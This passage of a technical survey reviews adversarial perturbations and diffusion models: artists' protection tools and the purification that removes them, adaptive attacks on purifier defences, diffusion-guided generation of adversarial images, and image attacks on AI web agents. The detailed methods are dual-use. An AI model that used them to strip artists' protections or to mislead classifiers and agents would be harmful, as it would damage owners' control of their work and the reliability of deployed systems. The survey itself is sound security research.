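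The order of moves does not by itself prove the conclusion. Someone who sends an encrypted message also moves first and cannot recall it, yet good encryption can hold for decades. But people must still be able to see a protected picture, so the published file contains nearly everything an imitator wants, and any program that processes the picture roughly as people do can recover it. The argument is strong for small perturbations because they leave the picture's content intact.

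### Updating the tool and raising the cost

The Glaze team responded to the study with version 2.1, which it modified to resist noisy upscaling. In the team's tests, the attack had a significant effect on version 1.1 and some effect on version 2.0, and version 2.1 resisted it better than either. The team published sample pictures but no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The team first tested with its own implementation of the upscaler, then found that the code Hönig and colleagues shared produced better pictures.

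Updates partly answer the first-mover argument, because artists can protect new work with the latest version and replace old files on their own sites. But they cannot replace copies in archives or in an imitator's collection, and the imitator chooses which copies to train on. Updates therefore most help artists whose style is still changing or who have published little.

The team also argues that removing more of the perturbation removes more of the style, because noisy upscaling replaces many of the artist's pixels with ones the diffusion model generates. Nie and colleagues described the same trade-off. According to the team, the loss is worst for faces, textured paintings and high-contrast art, while smooth pictures with flat colours are easiest to clean. The ratings in Hönig and colleagues' study suggest that the loss is usually modest, at least to lay people, but ten artists are too few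 to test the team's claim about each kind of art.

The main disagreement is about what a protection tool is for. The Glaze team compares it to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful even though people keep finding ways around them. The team thinks it is enough to make imitation harder. Hönig and colleagues want evidence of real security before artists depend on a tool.

The comparison with spam filters is weaker than it looks, because an updated filter protects against all the spam that arrives afterwards, while an updated version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone has already downloaded. Removal also seems quick. At the speed that Chen and colleagues measured, cleaning 18 pictures would take less than a minute and a half, whereas the original Glaze needed 1.2 minutes on a graphics card to protect a single picture. Still, a perturbation can stop imitators who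 don't know about it or don't bother to remove it. None of these studies measured how many imitators that describes.

### AntiPure and anti-tamper perturbation

Perhaps an owner could prepare for the purifier. The direct way is to include purification in the objective and maximise the personalised model's loss on $\mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta)$. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, rejected this because backpropagating through both purification and fine-tuning takes too much computation. Purification also adds random changes much larger than the perturbation, so the owner has little control over the fine pattern that comes out. Their method, AntiPure, tries to make the purifier itself damage the picture:

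$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert \mathrm{Pure}(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\rVert_\infty$$

They give three reasons why this is harder than spoiling personalisation. A pixel-space purifier has no encoder to exploit. Its weights stay fixed, so the perturbation cannot corrupt it through training. Purification also runs only the last, low-noise part of the denoising process, after the picture's layout has settled, so only fine detail is open to attack.

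AntiPure therefore works on fine detail. It raises the purifier's denoising loss with PGD and adds two terms. One strengthens the high-frequency DCT coefficients in small patches of the denoiser's predicted image, which tends to produce a faint grid. The other makes the denoiser predict similarly for the right step number and a wrong one, so that it cannot easily determine how much noise to remove.

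Yang and colleagues compared AntiPure with Anti-DreamBooth after light and heavy purification. The table gives results for DreamBooth models trained on CelebA-HQ portraits.

| Perturbation | Purification | FID | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37 | 0.69 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Light | 125 | 0.60 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Heavy | 77 | 0.64 |
| AntiPure | Light | 54 | 0.64 |
| AntiPure | Heavy | 78 | 0.60 |

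More purification weakened Anti-DreamBooth and strengthened AntiPure, as intended. But AntiPure matched Anti-DreamBooth on FID only after heavy purification, and the person was still recognisable at an identity score of 0.60. The results also don't include clean photographs put through the same purification, so the purifier alone may have caused much of the damage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AntiPure may not hide who the person is, and aim instead for artefacts that help people spot a fake. They call it a diagnostic method and assume that the owner knows the purifier's weights, which a model user has no reason to reveal.

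Anti-tamper perturbation instead tries to make removal detectable. The owner adds a fragile second pattern alongside the protective one. Purification damages both, and a personalisation service that checks for the fragile pattern can then refuse the picture. The protective pattern therefore doesn't have to survive every purifier, but the method depends on the service running the check, which someone who trains a model at home can skip.

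### Protection inside the model

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) proposes that companies releasing open models should share the work of protecting images. The developer trains the encoder and decoder to turn any picture carrying a known perturbation into a high-contrast pattern, while processing other pictures as before. The image owner's perturbation then only has to trigger this response, rather than exploit a weakness that later models may lack. Salman and colleagues suggested this kind of backdoor in 2023.

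The difficulty is then that anyone can change the model's weights once they are public. Kang and colleagues list four requirements for such a model: it should stop misuse of protected pictures, behave normally on others, recognise the perturbations made by existing tools, and keep doing all this after someone tries to retrain it. To meet the last requirement, they simulate the retraining while they train the model, and adjust the weights so that the protection remains afterwards. The short version of this method simulates only a few updates at a time, while the long version starts each simulation from the point that a longer attack has reached.

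They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a faint version of Mist. In the table, protection is the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and clean pictures, so a higher value is better for the owner. The last column shows how closely the new encoder and decoder reproduce clean pictures, compared with the original pair.

| Model | Protection at release | After retraining | Clean pictures |
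|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.23 | – | – |
| Protection only | 0.75 | 0.12 | 30.9 dB |
| Short simulation | 0.76 | 0.11 | 29.8 dB |
| Long simulation | 0.74 | 0.62 | 25.7 dB |

With the long simulation, most of the protection remained after 20 passes through the attacker's training pictures, whereas without it the protection disappeared after one pass. The simulation also raises the typical error on clean pictures to about 13 brightness levels, compared with 7 for protection alone, and this affects everyone who uses the model.

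The test favours the defence. The attack retrains only the encoder and is not adapted to the defence, and a second run left a protection score of 0.50 instead of 0.62. The defence also requires that the model user cannot get an unprotected version of the altered parts, although the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 is public. Purifying the picture first might also remove the signal. Kang and colleagues describe their result as a delay on one consumer graphics card rather than security. The delay could be useful for a new model that exists only in protected form, but few users would choose such a model if an equally good unprotected one were available.

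### When the purifier guards a classifier

DiffPure was designed to protect classifiers, where the purifier comes before the perturbation, the reverse of the order with Glaze. The operator of a classifier installs a purifier in front of it, and an attacker who knows the whole system then computes a perturbation to get past both. The purifier cannot change in response. A method that easily removes Glaze's perturbation may therefore fail here, because Glaze computes that perturbation without accounting for the purifier a model user will choose.

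Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right when an attacker perturbs each one. In CIFAR10 tests with perturbations limited to 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% for DiffPure. The best classifier trained on adversarial examples, with the same architecture and no extra data, reached 65.2%. DiffPure seemed to be the better defence, and it didn't require retraining the classifier.

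The figure was too high because the attack was too weak. Purification runs the denoiser many times, so ordinary backpropagation runs into the same memory problem as PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editing process. Many earlier studies avoided this with a shortcut called BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This works tolerably for JPEG compression or a blur. But as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out, diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean pictures, so the shortcut gives a poor gradient.

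Nie and colleagues used a better technique, the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. This takes little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice the result depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8% under otherwise similar attacks. Replacing BPDA in the same way lowered the robust accuracy of another purifier, GDMP, from 75.6% to 24.1%.

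Randomness misled the evaluations too. The purifier draws new noise every time, so a perturbation that works once may fail on the next run, and the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over $K$ runs:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(F(\mathrm{Pure}_k(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $\mathrm{Pure}_k$ the purifier with its $k$-th set of random draws. Lee and Kim found that PGD with this average was much stronger than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks that Nie and colleagues had used. With AutoAttack, DiffPure still scored 63.6%.

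### How DiffAttack differentiates through purification

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found a way to backpropagate through all the purification steps without running out of memory. The method recomputes intermediate results when it needs them:

1. Purify the perturbed picture once and store only the picture after each step.
2. Take the stored input to the last step and run that step again, this time keeping the network's intermediate results.
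3. Backpropagate through that one step, then delete the intermediate results.
4. Do the same for the step before it, and continue back to the original picture.

If $x'_t$ is the picture during denoising at noise level $t$, each round applies the chain rule once:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}\,\frac{\partial x'_t}{\partial x'_{t+1}}$$

The memory for the network's intermediate results no longer grows with the number of steps. The memory for the stored pictures does grow, but it is tiny by comparison. Kang and colleagues ran the method through 1,000 steps on one graphics card, while the usual approach could not complete 30 on the same card. The method adds roughly one more forward run of the purifier.

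A correct gradient can still be useless if it shrinks towards zero or blows up on its way through thousands of network layers. DiffAttack therefore adds an objective inside the purifier. Besides raising the classifier's loss, it pushes the pictures from the denoising process away from those at the same noise level in the noising process:

$$L_{\text{dev}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\;d(x_t,\,x'_t)\big]$$

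where $d$ is a distance and $w(t)$ a weight. Some of these terms have a much shorter path back to the input than the classifier's loss, so their gradients are more reliable. If the denoised pictures drift away from the noised ones, the purifier is no longer reconstructing the original, and the classifier is more likely to make a mistake. The objective worked best when Kang and colleagues applied it at noise levels spread over the whole process.

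DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 from 70.6% to 46.9%. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, it lowered the robust accuracy of DiffPure with a standard ResNet-50 from 40.9% to 28.1%. *ADBM* (2024) later measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at 45.8%, compared with 71.3% in the original evaluation, by using the full gradient, many PGD steps and many random draws.

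| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR10, 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: AutoAttack, adjoint gradient | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, adjoint gradient | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim: AutoAttack, without the adjoint method | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim: PGD, direct gradient | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack*: full gradient and added objective | 46.9% |
| *ADBM*: PGD, full gradient | 45.8% |

Three separately developed attacks thus put DiffPure's robustness at about 46%, well below the 65% of the adversarially trained classifier. Because the three results agree, 46% is a reasonable estimate for attacks of this type, but it is only an upper limit on the true robustness, since a better attack could lower it.

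### Evaluations up to 2026

Even the 46% figure may be due more to the purifier's randomness than to its removal of perturbations. In Nie and colleagues' original tests, switching from random to deterministic denoising with the same diffusion model reduced robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examined attacks on a purifier without its protective randomness, and concluded that purifiers mainly make effective attack directions hard to find and have little ability to remove a perturbation in such a direction. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly found that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation's effect.

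This is compatible with the successful removal of Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth. If a perturbation was designed without accounting for the purifier, the purifier can defeat it without restoring the exact original. A random change that moves the image away from the harmful direction is enough. An attacker who can average over those random changes is much more likely to find a perturbation that survives them.

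An attacker can also use patterns that denoisers are less able to remove. DiffBreak, an attack from 2025, makes broad, low-frequency changes and limits their visibility with a perceptual measure such as LPIPS instead of a per-pixel limit. In CIFAR10 tests in *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of both a standard DiffPure-type purifier and a one-step denoiser to 0.0%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 46%, because DiffBreak limits its changes differently. But it agrees with the earlier analysis of denoisers, in which patterns resembling ordinary variation between pictures were the hardest to erase.

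*TARO* also introduces a new purifier that withstood this attack far better, including when the perturbations were computed on DiffPure and transferred to it. DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for attacks by other researchers before relying on that result. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still lists memory and unstable gradients as obstacles to testing such defences properly. Text purifiers have had even less scrutiny. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nobody had published a successful adaptive attack on the two main ones as of June 2026.

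A newer use of purifiers is to protect AI agents that read web pages as images, since a perturbed picture might make the agent take the wrong action. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) evaluated several purifiers against an attack that used exact gradients through every run of the denoiser, averaged over random draws. To check whether the attack was strong enough, the researchers ran it longer on 20 shopping pages. The agent's accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points with one purifier and by 15 with another, so at least the second result had been too favourable. With a perturbation budget of 128/255, large enough to obliterate most of a page, accuracy was still 30% and 35% with the two purifiers. Some of those correct decisions may be lucky guesses, but the attack may also be missing perturbations that would work.

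## Diffusion denoisers as tools for making adversarial images

A purifier moves a perturbed image back towards images like those in its training data. An attacker can use the same effect to make better adversarial images, with the diffusion model as a tool rather than the target. Ordinary PGD leaves a noise-like pattern that people may notice and purifiers can often remove. By including a denoiser in the computation, the attacker can search for an image that misleads a classifier but still looks like an ordinary photograph.

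### Steering each denoising step with a classifier

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, generate the adversarial image from scratch. The attacker chooses a true class $y$, such as "mushroom", a wrong class $y_a$, and a classifier $f$ to fool. A diffusion model generates a picture of $y$ in the usual way, except that the program adjusts the result of every step:

$$x^*_{t-1} = u + s\,\sigma_t^2\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_{u}\log p_f(y_a \mid u)$$

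Here $u$ is the picture after the ordinary denoising step, $p_f(y_a \mid u)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise in that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the guidance. The full procedure is:

1. Start from random noise $x_T$.
2. Take one ordinary denoising step towards a picture of $y$.
3. Give the result to the classifier, after decoding it if the model works on latents, and compute the gradient for the wrong class.
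4. Add the scaled gradient and continue from there until the picture is finished.
5. Add the classifier's gradient at the finished picture to the starting noise, and return to line 2.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. The log-probability of a picture, given that the classifier outputs $y_a$, is the picture's unconditional log-probability plus $\log p_f(y_a \mid x)$ and a constant. Its gradient is therefore the sum of a term from the denoiser, which moves the picture towards a mushroom, and a term from the classifier, which moves it towards the wrong class $y_a$. The aim is a picture that people recognise as a mushroom but the classifier misclassifies. The rule has no clipping step because there is no original picture to stay close to. Guidance has little effect in the early steps, when the picture is too noisy for an ordinary classifier to recognise anything.

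Dai and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet classes with a latent diffusion model, whose ordinary pictures had an FID of 12.3. The table shows how often each attack fooled ResNet-50, a standard classifier. AutoAttack perturbed ordinary generated pictures by up to 8/255.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 56.2% | 22.2% | 26.5 | 0.5 |
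| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 92.4% | 41.6% | 16.2 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, any wrong class | 99.5% | 94.5% | 75.2% | 22.8 | 9.6 |

AdvDiff did much better against both defences, and its pictures stayed closer to the model's normal quality. The attack was stronger when any wrong class counted as success, but picture quality fell somewhat. The paper also reports SSIM, but AutoAttack's score of 0.21 is implausibly low for changes of at most eight levels. Even a perfectly flat patch would normally score about 0.48 with changes that small, so the SSIM scores were probably not computed by comparing each picture with its own original.

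Adversarial images made using ResNet-50 fooled other classifiers less reliably. AdvDiff fooled Inception v3 in 15% of cases when it targeted a chosen wrong class and 43% when it could aim for any wrong class, compared with 39% for AutoAttack. Averaged over eight defences, the success rates were 37% for AdvDiff with a chosen class, 69% with any wrong class, and 31% for AutoAttack. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, since every attack fooled AdvProp, one of the defended classifiers, at least 70% of the time, and the results include no error rate for generated pictures without an attack.

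Stronger guidance eventually ruins the pictures. According to *DPAC* (2025), this happens because the part of the classifier's gradient parallel to the denoiser's own direction pushes the picture away from the natural range. Removing that part improved the best FID only from 34.7 to 33.9, but the method reached its best FID with a third of the guidance strength.

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use the same adjustment with a pixel-space diffusion model and add an optional reference photograph. A saliency map $m$, with values from 0 to 1, marks the parts of the photograph that matter most to the classifier. After each adjusted step, the program blends in a copy of the photograph with the appropriate amount of noise:

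$$x_{t-1} = (1-m)\odot x^*_{t-1} + m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$$

The important parts therefore stay close to the photograph, while the rest can change more freely. The method can also attack face recognition, where the goal is similarity to another person's picture instead of a wrong class. Since a recognition network also works poorly on noisy images, the program compares that picture with the denoiser's estimate of the finished image.

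ScoreAdv fooled ResNet-50 on 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 92.1% for AdvDiff and 94.4% for PGD. The adversarial images also fooled nine other classifiers, with average success rates of 51% for ScoreAdv, 50% for AdvDiff and 24% for PGD. ScoreAdv's images had an FID of 45, compared with 73 for PGD's. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, ScoreAdv succeeded 58% of the time and PGD 31%.

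Purification with DiffPure lowered ScoreAdv's success rate on the ordinary Inception v3 from 93% to 75%, and PGD's from 94% to 43%. Huang and Tang suggest that alternating between denoising and adversarial changes makes the images more robust. This is plausible because a change that has survived many denoising steps is more likely to survive a few more.

### Running PGD through a denoiser

Diff-PGD starts from an existing photograph and keeps the pixel budget. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, change only the picture on which PGD computes the loss. If $D(x)$ is the result of adding a little noise to $x$ and denoising it, the update is

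$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x^k} L(f(D(x^{k})),\, y)\big)$$

Each iteration denoises the current image, gives the denoised version to the classifier, and backpropagates the loss through the classifier and the denoising steps. The rest of the step is ordinary PGD, with a budget of 16/255 in the main tests. The denoised version never replaces the image being optimised, although the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* loosely describes the method as pulling the perturbed image back to the natural range at every step. The method therefore produces two adversarial images, the perturbed one, which stays within the budget, and its denoised version, which looks more natural but is not itself clipped.

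This is almost the same computation as attacking a classifier behind a purifier, so the images unsurprisingly remain adversarial after purification. With a purifier in front of ResNet-50, ordinary PGD succeeded in 35% of cases, Diff-PGD's perturbed images in 88% and their denoised versions in 72%. The advantage was smaller on a purified ResNet-101, which the attack had not used. The corresponding success rates there were 18%, 38% and 36%.

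Xue and colleagues use example pictures to support their claim that Diff-PGD's images look more natural. PGD's changes look like fine noise, while Diff-PGD's are smoother and follow local detail. The same approach also produces printed patches, which need no limit on how much each pixel can change. When one patch, optimised from a picture of a cat, was stuck to a backpack, the classifier labelled a phone photograph of it as a Yorkshire terrier.

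Diff-PGD takes a lot of time and memory because it differentiates through the denoiser. A faster version treats the denoiser's derivative as a constant, the same shortcut as in the score-distillation loss. This halves the computing time and cuts memory use by three quarters, and the success rate remains high.

### What "small" means without a pixel budget

AdvDiff produces unrestricted adversarial examples, meaning that there is no limit on how much each pixel value can change. A picture generated from scratch has no original to measure a change from. Even when there is an original, an attack might repaint an entire wall, which changes thousands of pixels by a large amount but may look normal. Unrestricted examples are therefore judged by whether people find them natural.

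Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a formal definition for attacks that start from a real picture $x$ and produce $x'$. People must give both pictures the same label, and the classifier must be right about $x$ but wrong about $x'$. The third condition replaces the budget:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta$$

where $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified a picture looks. The limit $\Delta$ now applies to people's opinions, so checking it requires a survey.

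Asking people to label the picture is a much easier test, because they can recognise a church and still see that something is wrong with the picture. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which used an older type of image generator, the majority of three raters chose the intended label for 99.2% of the adversarial pictures.

Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people to rate real and adversarial pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with a tolerance of 0.2. They tested three diffusion-based attacks and three that change colours, all against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. (The DiffAttack in the table is a different method from the attack on purifiers with the same name.)

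| Attack | Classifier fooled | Rating, adversarial | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (recolouring) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

None of the six attacks came close to the tolerance. AdvPP had the smallest gap, at 1.1 points, but it rarely fooled the classifier. The test was demanding because participants knew to look for changes and half of the pictures they rated were adversarial. Attacks may also need to make larger changes to fool a classifier trained to resist small perturbations.

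The study did not include AdvDiff or ScoreAdv, but it weakens the case for their realism, which is based largely on FID and similar scores. People gave Natural Color Fool the lowest average rating, yet it had the best Fréchet distance, a score calculated like FID but with features from a different network. A low FID is therefore poor evidence that people would accept an adversarial picture as real.

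### An attack without the classifier's gradients

AdvDiff and Diff-PGD need the classifier's weights to compute gradients. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use only the probabilities that the classifier returns. Their program encodes a photograph with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and runs the last five denoising steps backwards to find a noisy latent. It tunes the vector that stands for an empty prompt so that denoising this latent reproduces the photograph. It then denoises the latent again and changes it slightly after each step. To find a useful change, it tries random directions $u_k$ and measures how each affects $S$, the log-probability of the most likely wrong class:

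$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{\eta}\,u_k$$

Directions that raise $S$ get a positive weight and those that lower it get a negative weight, so the weighted sum approximates the gradient of $S$. Each update changes a latent entry by at most 0.1, and the remaining denoising steps turn the change into ordinary-looking detail.

With up to 720 queries per picture, the new method lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers from 89% to 12%. The best attack that relied on transfer from other classifiers lowered it to 18%. FID was 60 for the new method and 72 for the transfer attack, compared with 58 for the original photographs. On four adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy fell from 83% to 10%.

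Chen and colleagues also tested how much the diffusion model contributes by itself. When they guided the denoising towards the most likely wrong class but did not use queries to change the latent, ResNet-50 still classified 85% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was 21% with the query-based changes alone and 14% with both, so most of the attack's strength comes from querying the classifier.

### The protective diffusion model

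*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, November 2026) introduces a denoiser for image owners too. This protective diffusion model is trained once and can then be used on any number of photographs. PGD has to start again for each photograph, which takes 92 seconds with Anti-DreamBooth and almost 28 minutes with MetaCloak on an RTX 5090 graphics card. The protective model takes random noise and the clean photograph as inputs, and removes the noise over 50 steps to produce a perturbation for that photograph within a budget of 12/255.

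The model is separate from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the surrogate whose training it is meant to spoil. It has only 36 million weights and learns what effective perturbations look like, so it needs examples of them. These come from a teacher, which is ordinary PGD with a new objective. Let $r_p$ be the surrogate's error on the perturbed picture, the predicted noise minus the added noise, and $r_t$ its average error on a fixed target picture. The teacher maximises

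$$\frac{\langle r_p,\, r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

which is the length of the error in the target's direction. Park and colleagues follow the theory of Zheng and colleagues that a model learns a damaging bias more easily if every training picture causes the same error. They object to the squared distance used in ACE because it also penalises large errors. In their test at 12/255, minimising the squared distance between $r_p$ and $r_t$ shrank the error from 40.5 to 33.2, while the new objective raised it to 52.1.

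Training has three stages:

1. The teacher perturbs 10,000 faces and artworks, with randomly chosen step sizes and between 50 and 250 steps, so that the examples vary.
2. In distillation, the program adds noise to the teacher's perturbations and trains the model to remove it.
3. In reward training, the model samples its own perturbations and learns to score higher on the teacher's objective. Before scoring, the program may compress the picture, resize it or add noise.

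Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps would take too much memory, so the reward stage uses two randomly chosen steps and estimates the finished perturbation from each. The three stages take about 34 GPU-hours in total.

Park and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on protected pictures of 20 people and 20 artists. The face score in the table is the share of portraits with a detectable face multiplied by their identity score. Lower values are better for the pictures' owner in every column.

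| Method | Seconds per image | LPIPS, faces | Face score | Style similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | – | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mist | 11.3 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| ACE | 33.6 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Protective diffusion model | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Same model, weaker perturbation | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

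The model was the fastest and strongest method in the table. Its full-strength perturbation was slightly more visible than the others, but the weaker version was less visible on faces and still protected better. The teacher took 10.4 seconds per picture to give about the same protection. With distillation alone, the model gave much weaker protection.

Using many denoising steps also helped. When the same network produced the perturbation in a single pass, style similarity on a smaller test set rose from 0.15 to 0.23. The difference was smaller on faces.

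The new objective probably contributes more to the protection than the diffusion model does, since ordinary PGD with that objective is just as strong. The results also support the theory of a learned bias. Raising the error without a fixed direction produced an even larger error, 57.4, but left a face score of 0.35, compared with 0.07 for the new objective. Direction alone was not enough either, since using the squared distance to the same target left a score of 0.36.

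JPEG compression at quality 75 raised the model's face score only to 0.12, but purification by noisy upscaling raised it to 0.41, the same as for unprotected pictures. The perturbations worked almost as well on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On SDXL, a larger model with a different encoder, the face score was 0.46, compared with 0.66 without protection.

### From vulnerability to use as a tool

The protective diffusion model generates perturbations that exploit the vulnerability of a separate network, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The generating network could work just as well if it were completely robust to such perturbations. The protective diffusion model is therefore not evidence that denoisers make good adversarial tools because they are themselves vulnerable.

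A diffusion model is vulnerable if some small change to its input spoils its output. Even a perfectly robust model can be useful for attacking a classifier that makes mistakes on natural-looking pictures, for instance by generating such pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. If the classifier agreed with people about every natural picture, no denoiser could produce a natural picture that fooled it, however fragile the denoiser was.

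The inference works only if vulnerability provides what such a tool needs, possibly usable gradients. AdvDM and its successors show that gradients through the encoder and a single run of the denoiser contain useful information. Gradients through longer chains are less reliable. Kang and colleagues warned of this for purifiers, and the attacks on robot policies also suggested it.

These problems matter less for the tools than one might expect, because only the standard version of Diff-PGD backpropagates the attack's loss through a chain of denoising steps, and it uses just three steps in the main tests. The faster version skips the denoiser's derivative. AdvDiff gets its gradient from the classifier and never backpropagates through the denoiser. Chen and colleagues tune an input of the denoiser before the attack, but then estimate the attack's direction from queries.

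A tool for making natural-looking pictures also needs a good model of natural images. The best evidence that denoisers provide one comes from purification, where they replace a perturbation with detail plausible enough for a good imitation of an artist's style. Their vulnerability to perturbations is little evidence either way. A high denoising loss on a perturbed photograph may even be correct, since cameras hardly ever produce such patterns. In the score distillation results, however, lowering the loss made edits blurry, which suggests that a picture that is likely under the model doesn't necessarily look natural to people. The ratings collected by Fazlija and colleagues and the loss of quality under strong guidance also support this. The protective diffusion model doesn't need a good model of natural images, because it generates perturbations instead of pictures.

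Vulnerability is most clearly a disadvantage in the denoiser itself. Every adjustment in AdvDiff or ScoreAdv slightly perturbs the denoiser's next input, and if such changes easily ruined the output, the finished pictures would be useless. The methods avoid much of this risk because the main weakness of latent diffusion models seems to be in the encoder. AdvDiff starts from noise and doesn't use the encoder, while Chen and colleagues encode only the clean photograph. ScoreAdv uses a pixel-space model, a type that most earlier attacks hardly affected.

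A denoiser that erased every change would also be useless, because it would undo the guidance. The tool works best if the denoiser removes noise-like changes and lets natural-looking ones through. Attacks on pixel-space models showed roughly this behaviour. AdvDM's pattern disappeared, while AtkPDM+ had some success with changes that looked like altered detail. Attacks on DiffPure exploit the same behaviour by using perturbations that survive purification. This is the part of the inference that holds up, since a denoiser that is sensitive to natural-looking changes is easier both to attack and to steer.

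A direct test of whether a more robust denoiser makes a better tool would use several denoisers of known vulnerability against the same classifier, with everything else held fixed. The closest comparison is between AdvDiff's latent model and ScoreAdv's pixel-space model. Both fooled ResNet-50 more than 90% of the time. But the two methods also differ in their settings and in their use of a reference photograph, so we can't tell from the small difference between their success rates whether robustness helps.
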